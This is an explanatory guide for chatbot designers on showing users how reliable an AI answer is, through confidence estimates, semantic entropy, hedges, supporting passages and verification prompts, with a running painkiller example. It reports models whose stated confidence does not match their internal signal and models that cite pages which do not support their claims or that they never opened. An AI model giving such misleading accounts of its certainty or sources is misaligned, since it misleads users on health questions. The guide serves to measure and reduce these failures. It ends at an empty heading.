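Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a number in a single reply, but the number depends partly on how they ask. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), switching between equivalent prompts changed the scores for the same fixed answers by 4 to 8 points on average. The stated number may also leave out information the model has. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models, though the models' stated confidence hardly followed it. Adjusting the models so that the number followed the signal lowered the calibration error, but this requires access to a model's internals.

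The designer can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to measure agreement in meaning rather than wording. For the painkiller question it would work like this:

1. The software asks the model the question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
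2. A language model compares the answers and groups those that imply each other. "Anyone on lisinopril can take ibuprofen" and "The combination is safe for everyone" go together. "It's safe for a few days if your kidneys are healthy" goes in another group, because it doesn't imply that the combination is safe for everyone.
3. The software calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

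Suppose six answers call the combination safe for everyone, three advise against regular use and one forbids it altogether. Then

semantic entropy = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and about 2.30 if they all differed. A simpler measure, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes, is the share of answers in the largest group, here 60%. That doesn't mean the answer has a 60% chance of being right. The designer still has to compare the figure with marked answers.

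Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. The models were small or old, such as Llama 2. For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer and sampled new answers to those questions. Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes an estimate that needs less.

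### Errors that a model repeats

If all ten answers are "safe for everyone" and that is wrong, the semantic entropy is still 0, the best possible score. Farquhar described this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

The painkiller error could well be of this kind if it comes from half-truths in the training text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUC of only 0.58 on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

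*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) summarises an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which the contrast is sharper. They sampled fifteen answers to each question. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 for detecting errors that varied between samples, but 0.46 for errors that appeared in every sample. An AUC below 0.5 means these repeated errors tended to look slightly safer than right answers.

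Repeated errors are fairly common. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* reports nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and eight from a Claude Sonnet model. Three further samples all supported the wrong answer in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Claude cases. These numbers are tiny, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* cites a much larger test on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The same paper reports that reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more consistent. A reasoning model may therefore make fewer errors, but repeated sampling would miss a larger share of them.

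Answers can agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models answering multiple-choice questions partly favoured certain letter positions, so designers who test with such questions should shuffle the options between samples.

The other two estimates have the same weakness, because a misconception learned in training can also raise the probability of the false answer and the stated confidence in it. The designer needs evidence from outside the model, such as the log of marked answers. If the logged answers about combining medicines are often wrong, the targeted warning should appear on those questions even when all ten samples agree.

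### How well calibrated recent models are

The most direct comparison is by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, who asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average of

(confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total, but a wrong answer at 30% adds only 0.09. Someone who guessed among the four options and always said "25%" would average 0.1875.

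Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, though it was one of Google's newer models at the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this rests on a difference between the top two scores that is too small to show at three decimals. The wide spread among the 15 models matters more to designers, because it means they can't assume that a recent model's confidence figures are usable.

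GPT-5's score also varied with its settings, from 0.117 at standard reasoning effort to 0.141 at low effort, which is another reason to test the version that most users get. The questions were also unusual, in that a quarter of them asked for facts that no model could be expected to supply, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Results on medical questions are similar. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), GPT-5's confidence was slightly below its accuracy, while GPT-4o was overconfident. A Mistral model got about half the questions right but stated a confidence close to 100%. All the models' confidence stayed high even in the condition with the most uncertainty. These results are a reason to measure calibration, but the designer may find something different because companies have released newer models since both studies.

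### Choose how to show it

Suppose the ten answers to the painkiller question split six, three and one, as above, and the marked log confirms that answers with this much disagreement are often wrong. The designer could show this in several ways:

| Display | What the user would see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but ibuprofen seems to be safe with lisinopril for everyone." | Vague about how likely an error is |
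| Number | "60% confidence" | Users may not know what the figure measures |
| Coloured badge | An amber label reading "Low confidence" | Covers the whole answer, including the parts that are right |
| Highlighting | The words "for everyone" marked in the answer | Unmarked words may look as if somebody has checked them |

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence for matching the wording of answers to the model's confidence. The 301 participants read answers from one of three models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they took from its token probabilities and didn't show to participants. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points.

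| Model | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |

With ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The models' confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that was missing from their explanations.

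In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people gave higher estimates when the wording was surer. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. This narrowed both gaps, and people's AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69.

The researchers simulated the matching and chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to suit the same data. The benefit doesn't depend entirely on that choice, because for GPT-3.5 the error averaged 20.3 points across all the cut-offs they tried, still below 26.4. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They didn't know enough to replace the doubtful answers, so a hedge on the painkiller answer, like a warning, needs to come with a pointer to the leaflet or a pharmacist.

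Longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If a designer adds a hedge to a long, detailed answer, the length may cancel some of the hedge's effect.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured what people did after reading a hedge. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. For some of them, half the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but…") or an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but…"). The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

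| What people saw | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", raised overall accuracy significantly. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that was not significant. The difference between the two kinds was not significant either, so the study gives only weak grounds for preferring first-person hedges. People in the first-person group also searched the internet more often after a hedged answer (34%) than after an unhedged one (23%), as a designer would want.

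This is an early result from an unusual setting. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. Hedges could still help because half the answers were wrong and people had other sources. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would fall almost entirely on right answers, where they can do harm. In the study, when the AI was right, an impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%.

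### What happened with labels and percentages

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of confidence labels and numbers, combined eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 more. In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

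In the experiment, each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, another blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with either no signal or one of five: a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same message in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with matching wording.

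People rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when they saw a high-confidence signal and 3.62 when they saw a low-confidence one. The ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. A high-confidence signal therefore raised an answer's rating about as much as being right did, and Warren and colleagues found no sign that it helped right answers more than wrong ones.

The format made little difference. Labels led to slightly more trust than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. More trust is not in itself an advantage when the answer may be wrong.

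The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right. After that, the kind of signal no longer affected people's trust or their impression of the chatbot, and the correctness of the answer mattered far more. This doesn't much weaken the case for confidence signals, which are meant for users who don't yet know the answer. But a display can't protect a chatbot's reputation once users discover an error. Trust also fell further, on average, among people who had seen a high-confidence signal.

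The experiment doesn't show whether an informative confidence signal would help users. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence independently of correctness, so the signals carried no information about whether an answer was correct. Participants also only rated a screenshot and had no decision to make.

### Highlight the doubtful words

Highlighting could suit the painkiller answer especially well, because most of it may be true and the error is in the words "for everyone". One interviewee also asked for doubtful passages to be shown in bold, with a request to check them.

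Warren and colleagues cite several studies of showing users how sure a chatbot is. In a study by Do and colleagues, answers were easier to check and users trusted them more when parts were highlighted according to how factual they were. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that programmers worked faster when the software marked code they would probably need to edit. Bo, Wan and Anderson found that highlighting reduced overreliance but made people reject more right answers.

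In long answers, later errors can also be harder to detect than the first. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that one false claim in an answer makes another more likely, and that semantic entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, is about 30% lower on the false claims that follow than on the first. The tests used small models. If larger ones behave the same way, the software might highlight "safe for everyone" but leave the next sentence, "so you don't need to ask a pharmacist", unmarked. The designer could extend the highlight to every claim that depends on the doubtful one.

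### Objections and replies

People don't agree on what a confidence figure means. Some of Warren's interviewees took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, adding, "So I wouldn't need to do that". People also interpret hedging phrases in different ways. A few of Kim's participants thought the hedges were there to avoid liability or to make the AI seem human.

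The designer can reduce this confusion by stating what was counted. "Of 100 past answers with this rating, about 65 were right" is harder to mistake for a claim that somebody has checked the current answer. None of these studies tested such a sentence, so the designer should ask some users to explain it in their own words.

If a chatbot hedges every answer, the hedges don't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, and users may also stop using it. Kim's participants were less inclined to use the AI after seeing first-person hedges on half its answers. Designers can address this by hedging only when the chatbot's confidence is below a chosen level, and checking in the log that errors are more common among those answers. If they aren't, the hedges serve only as a general warning.

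The most serious objection to a confidence display is that it makes confident errors more convincing, as Warren's ratings suggest. A designer can avoid much of this by marking only low-confidence answers. Users might then read the absence of a mark as approval, but Kim's results offer some reassurance. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people who saw impersonal hedges on other answers were right 32.8% of the time, almost the same as people who never saw a hedge (33.0%). People who saw first-person hedges on other answers did better, at 43.6%. However, this was an exploratory analysis of eight questions, and people who use a chatbot for months may come to rely on the missing mark.

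For the painkiller question, the chatbot can therefore mark "for everyone" as doubtful if its ten answers disagree. Even if they all agree, it should show the warning about combining medicines, without a confidence figure beside it.

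## Give sources that users can open and check

If the chatbot gives the same wrong answer about ibuprofen ten times, comparing the answers with one another won't expose the error. Comparing them with a document from outside the model could. The chatbot can refer to such a document in three ways, which give the user very different chances of finding the error:

| Form | What the user sees | What the user can check |
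|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | "Official guidance says that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril for everyone." | Nothing, because the answer doesn't identify the guidance |
| Link | "Ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril for everyone", followed by a link to the NHS page on lisinopril | The page, if they open it and find the right line |
| Supporting passage | "Check with a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen", followed by the lines from the NHS page that list ibuprofen among medicines that may not mix well with lisinopril | The claim itself, without leaving the chat |

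A chatbot can attach a claim of authority or a link to the false answer as easily as to a right one. The answer in the last row differs because nothing on the NHS page supports "safe for everyone". If the designer requires a supporting passage, the software may catch the error before the user sees it.

### Sources in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Ahana Biswas and Yu-Ru Lin counted how often chatbots' answers invoked authority and how often they included links. They collected 489,283 answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that users had published or agreed to share. In 368,644 pairs, the answer contained something checkable and the user's reply engaged with it. Of these answers, 31.9% invoked research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

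The first figure is probably too high. The software searched for set phrases, and a person who reviewed about 20 of the flagged answers agreed with 67% of the flags. At that rate, the corrected figure is about 21%, still 16 times the share of answers with a web address.

The second figure understates what users saw, because saved conversations often lose the panel of sources. Only 0.5% of the Perplexity answers in the data contained a web address. Yet when *Sources of Truth* (2026) asked the live products mental-health questions, 379 of Perplexity's 380 answers had citations, as did about 85% of ChatGPT's. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found citations in 91.2% of 2,848 answers from four AI search engines. The gap that Biswas and Lin found therefore applies to the saved text, and current search products provide many more links.

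Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the 368,644 answers. A language model labelled the users' replies, counting "Are you sure?" as checking and a correction as challenging. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging ones. The reviewer didn't look for checks the model had missed, and no second person tested whether the categories were clear.

The logs also don't record clicks or searches elsewhere. A user who rang a pharmacist and then carried on chatting counts as having accepted the answer, while one who closed the chat isn't in the data. But "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the user is only asking the same chatbot again. The 28.7% therefore measures how often people question an answer in the chat, and the share who verify one could be higher or lower.

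### How often the source supports the claim

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a readable citation (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited said this.

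Results from ordinary conversations are similar. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and tested models from the same companies directly. Depending on the system, 30% to 46% of claims had support in the citation immediately after them. This is lower than Google's figure partly because it includes claims without a citation. Some of the other claims had support elsewhere in the answer's citations or on pages the chatbot had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in anything the chatbot had retrieved.

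Invented links made up only 1% to 2% of citations, so a designer who tests only whether links open will miss most of the problem. Products that write long research reports may do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. But on another benchmark it cites, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

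One possible reason for mismatches is that models cite pages they haven't fully read. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two OpenAI models opened 9% to 30% of the links they cited, and two Claude models fetched the full text of fewer than 4%. The models may have read extracts in the search results, but an extract about ibuprofen could easily leave out the warning about lisinopril.

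Citations also don't reliably show whether an answer is right. Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relationship between accuracy and the share of statements that the sources supported. Overviews without any sources scored about as well as the rest. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on news questions and found that those that cited more often were not significantly more accurate, though six models are too few to rule out a link.

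### What explanations and sources do to reliance

Many chatbots explain their answers without being asked, and designers might hope that this helps users spot errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with sources in an experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right on four of them. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. People could open the links but not search for themselves.

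| What Theta showed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. Sources had a more useful effect, because people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. (People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw the answer alone because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

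The best combination of sources and explanations depends on how accurate the chatbot is. In the experiment, people who had sources were right about 52% of the time, with or without an explanation. If the same acceptance rates held for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, removing the explanations would lower users' accuracy from 77% to 71%.

Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had this fault, so the particular questions may account for some of the difference. Even so, the software should point out or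 correct such contradictions, for example when the painkiller answer begins with "safe for everyone" but later tells people with kidney disease to see a doctor.

### Citations that reassure people who don't read them

In the experiment, sources helped under good conditions, with real and relevant links to pages that were generally accurate. Even so, people opened a source for only about 26% of the answers that had one, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any.

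In ordinary use, people open sources much less often. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. The researchers counted only the first three sources, so the true rate may be slightly higher. Many of these searches probably didn't need a check, but a designer can still expect few people to open a source just because it is linked.

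Users may open few sources even when they are asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but clicked on only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%. They mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

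An unopened citation can still make an answer more convincing. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how much they trusted its answers. Some answers had one or five citations, and for some people these were taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them, and checking meant only hovering over a number to see the web address. A larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), also found that links raised trust even when they were incorrect or invented.

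A link to the NHS beside the claim "safe for everyone" could do more harm than no link, because most users wouldn't open it and many would assume that the NHS agreed.

Theta's sources probably helped partly because people read them, although *Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests they may have helped mainly by looking credible, since so few people opened them. Credible-looking links should also have made Theta's wrong answers more convincing, yet people accepted fewer of those. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. However, the people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with.

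Nearly two thirds of the people who opened a source still ended up with the wrong answer. Even experts can misjudge a source they have read. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then looked at a model's answer and judged whether its sources supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the sources didn't support the model, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought the sources did. The numbers are small, and a physician already persuaded by the answer may have read the source more generously. The user with the sore back could likewise think a page supports the chatbot because it calls ibuprofen suitable for most adults, even though it doesn't mention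 lisinopril.

### Put the passage in the answer

Few people open links, so for answers that need a check, the designer should show the relevant passage from the start. Warren and colleagues showed their interviewees designs in which an excerpt from the source popped up after a click, but a user who never clicks wouldn't see it.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested three aids for people checking answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI-written explanation. People with the paragraphs were faster than those with the full article and judged the answers about as accurately. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them caught fewer errors. The designer should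 therefore quote the source instead of having the chatbot summarise it. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full document may work better for complex answers, so the quoted passage should link to its place in that document.

The link and passage should come directly after the claim they support. If the painkiller answer ends with a list of five pages, the user can't tell which, if any, supports the words "for everyone".

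A hedge may encourage people to open the source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a November 2025 workshop paper by Sohn, Hong and Park, describes a study in which six people saw answers with either a matching or an unrelated source. They opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% when it didn't. The hedge reduced acceptance of the answers from 60.0% to 50.0% when the source was unrelated and from 63.3% to 56.7% when it matched. Each condition had 60 answers, so acceptance fell by six answers and four answers respectively, a difference far too small to show that hedges work better with unrelated sources. Every answer had a citation, so the study can't show whether citations raise acceptance.

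### Check the match before showing the answer

The software can compare each claim with its source before the user sees either. For the painkiller question, it would work like this:

1. The software splits the answer into separate claims, including "ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril for everyone".
2. It fetches the cited page and finds the passages about both medicines. It also searches the official label, in case the chatbot has cited a weak source.
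3. A second model judges whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.
4. If a passage supports the claim, the software shows the two together. If a passage contradicts the claim, the chatbot rewrites the answer and the software checks it again. If no passage settles it, the user sees "I found no source for this".

The check must cover the whole claim. A passage saying that some patients can take both medicines supports "safe for some people" but not "safe for everyone".

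Agnoli and colleagues compared their automatic checker with human judgements of 100 statements. People judged that the sources supported 67 of the statements but not the other 33. The checker passed 51 of the 67 and 3 of the 33. If software had shown only the citations that passed, 94% would have been sound instead of 67%, but users would have lost 16 sound ones. A designer could send the rejected statements to a slower, more accurate check instead of removing their citations immediately.

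When the software finds a conflict but can't determine which side is right, it can show the conflict to the user. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a data analysis chatbot that highlights supporting data in blue and inconsistent data in red when a user asks for a fact check. For a question about medicines, the chatbot should also refer the user to a pharmacist, because a layperson may not know which source to believe.

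The message that no source was found is useful only if the claims it marks are more likely than others to be wrong. Amani and colleagues found some evidence that they would be. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by the adjoining citation scored 3.47 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 2.84 for claims with no support in the search results. Agnoli and colleagues found no such difference between whole overviews with and without citations, so the designer should test the message on individual claims in the log of marked answers.

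The check shows whether a source supports a claim, but the source itself may be wrong or out of date. Google's overviews relied more on commercial health publishers, and less on government and academic sites, than its ordinary search results did. For questions about medicines, the designer can have a pharmacist choose the sources in advance, starting with official labels and the NHS, and review the list whenever the guidance changes.

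## Ask users to think or verify before they accept an answer

An NHS passage beside the painkiller answer helps only if the user reads it. Many will stop reading at "safe for everyone", so the designer can ask users to check the answer (a verification prompt) or to think before accepting it (a cognitive forcing function). The table lists the main designs, roughly in order of increasing effort for the user.

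| Design | What the user has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder icon | Notice a small symbol that means the answer may be wrong | Easy to ignore |
| Optional check button | Decide to click, then read the result | People who trust the answer may not click |
| Required check | Click before going on | People can click without reading |
| Delay | Wait for the answer | The wait may look like careful thought by the chatbot |
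| Own answer first | Commit to an answer, then compare it with the chatbot's | Little help to someone who knows nothing about the subject |
| Evidence without the answer | Work out the answer from the evidence | Too slow for most questions |

For the painkiller question, an optional check could be a button under the answer reading "Compare this with the lisinopril label". Clicking it would open this:

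> The official label warns that painkillers like ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of people who take lisinopril and are elderly, short of fluid or already have poor kidney function.
>
> Does this agree with the answer above? Yes / No / I can't tell

Users who choose "No" or "I can't tell" would see advice to ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. The question is there because people can open a source and still miss that it contradicts the chatbot.

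A design that asks for the user's own answer first would hold back the chatbot's answer and show this:

> Who should avoid ibuprofen while taking lisinopril? Nobody / Some people / Everyone / I don't know

A user who chooses "Some people" will probably notice the conflict with "safe for everyone", but one who chooses "Nobody" will think the chatbot has confirmed their answer. A user who chooses "I don't know" should see the label before the chatbot's answer, because people in the film experiments readily replaced "I don't know" with a false answer.

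### An icon, an optional check and a required check

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, compared the three lightest designs in a preregistered experiment with 477 people, who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person asked the assistant one question from a prepared list and received false information. In one case, the assistant claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State news article).

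The assistant was either more or less conversational and came with one of four verification options: no check, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button people could click to check the information, or a button they had to click to go on. This made eight groups of about 60 people each.

People put more trust in the more conversational assistant, even though it was wrong. Liao and Sundar think its style made people less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements.

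Trust fell only among people who clicked on a check, not among those who just saw the icon. Nearly half of the people with the optional button used it. That is far more often than people open sources in ordinary use, but these participants knew they were testing a product and had only one answer to check.

The researchers randomly assigned who got an optional button, but participants chose whether to click it, so the comparison between people who clicked and people who didn't is not randomised. Someone who already found the claim about ginger absurd was probably more likely to click, and would have given it a low rating anyway. The fair comparison is between everyone who had the button, including those who ignored it, and everyone who had no check. If clicking lowered credibility ratings by one point and half the group clicked, the group's average would fall by only half a point.

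The required check avoids this problem because trusting people had to click too. Any difference beyond chance between people given this check and people given none must come from the check. However, the study's abstract combines the two buttons when it reports lower credibility among people who acted on a check. The result is therefore better evidence for choosing a button over an icon than for making people click.

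Since the assistant was always wrong, the experiment also can't show whether a check would make people distrust right answers.

### The first test of cognitive forcing with AI advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who may be settling on a diagnosis too quickly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

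The simpler designs showed people the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made them click to see the suggestion, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

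Forcing people to think before they accepted an AI's suggestion reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy, apparently because people also rejected more correct suggestions. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. If these rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower people's accuracy from about 69% to 65%.

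The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to make people write an answer when a click might be enough.

People found the forcing designs more complex. On average they also liked and trusted them slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, and this correlation is stronger evidence of a trade-off.

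Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into two halves by how much they enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped both halves pick the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy hard thinking more and from 9% to 26% among the rest. When people also had to choose the best replacement, only the half who enjoy hard thinking more improved significantly, from 2% to 11%, while the other half went from 3% to 6%. The half who improved also liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less, so the people who benefit most may be the first to switch such a feature off.

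### Tests with language models

Results with language models have been less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 employees of a large company to edit a model's answers to questions about staff benefits and travel rules. Each person did eight tasks with a reference document on the screen, and half of the model's answers were false. In half of the tasks, people had to write their own answer first, read the document first, or work with relevant passages highlighted. False answers lowered the quality of the final text, and these forcing designs did not significantly reduce that harm.

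There may have been little harm left to prevent. People used the model's text in 92% of the tasks where it was right and only 13% of those where it was false, probably because they had the right document in front of them and were told to check it.

Writing an answer first did not always stop people from accepting the model's false one. One participant wrote that they didn't have the information, saw the model's false answer, and then submitted a version of it. Others added the false text to a correct answer, even when the two conflicted. One told a customer they could use the company's credit card for a private hotel stay, then told them to pay with their own card.

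People who had to write first in some tasks also seemed to rely on the model more in tasks without that requirement, perhaps to save effort, though this could be due to chance. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend requiring users to write first only when the AI is not highly confident. That would keep prompts rare, but it could miss the painkiller error if the chatbot repeats it consistently.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested asking users questions about the AI's work. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step failed, and a third had to do both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

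People who had to identify an assumption missed the fewest errors. They missed significantly fewer than people asked about a failed step, but not significantly fewer than the control group. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, the odds of judging the AI's work correctly were 55% lower with the assumption question than in the control group. The paper's conclusion that this question reduces overreliance therefore needs another test. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit. Users rated the question about a failed step as more helpful, although people who answered it missed the most errors, so users' ratings are not a good basis for choosing a prompt.

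*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that AI recommendations biased 373 people's judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and that three forcing designs failed to reduce this bias. It also reports that partial AI solutions, which left people to work out the rest, reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better. Blanchard and colleagues list a similar design in which the advice implies an answer without stating it. Making someone with a sore back work out the answer from a drug label would test their reading, so the designer should show the evidence and the answer together.

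A delay by itself could do harm. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, had 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a model to start answering. The wait time did not change how people used the model, but those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful. Many people took a longer wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating. A pause before a claim such as "safe for everyone" could therefore make the claim more convincing.

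The designer could give users something to read while they wait for an answer. *VArify* (2026) describes a system for checking answers about food science. The system shows users the retrieved evidence before the answer. One participant studied the evidence first, but another found the order confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the control that revealed the answer.

### When a check is worth the effort

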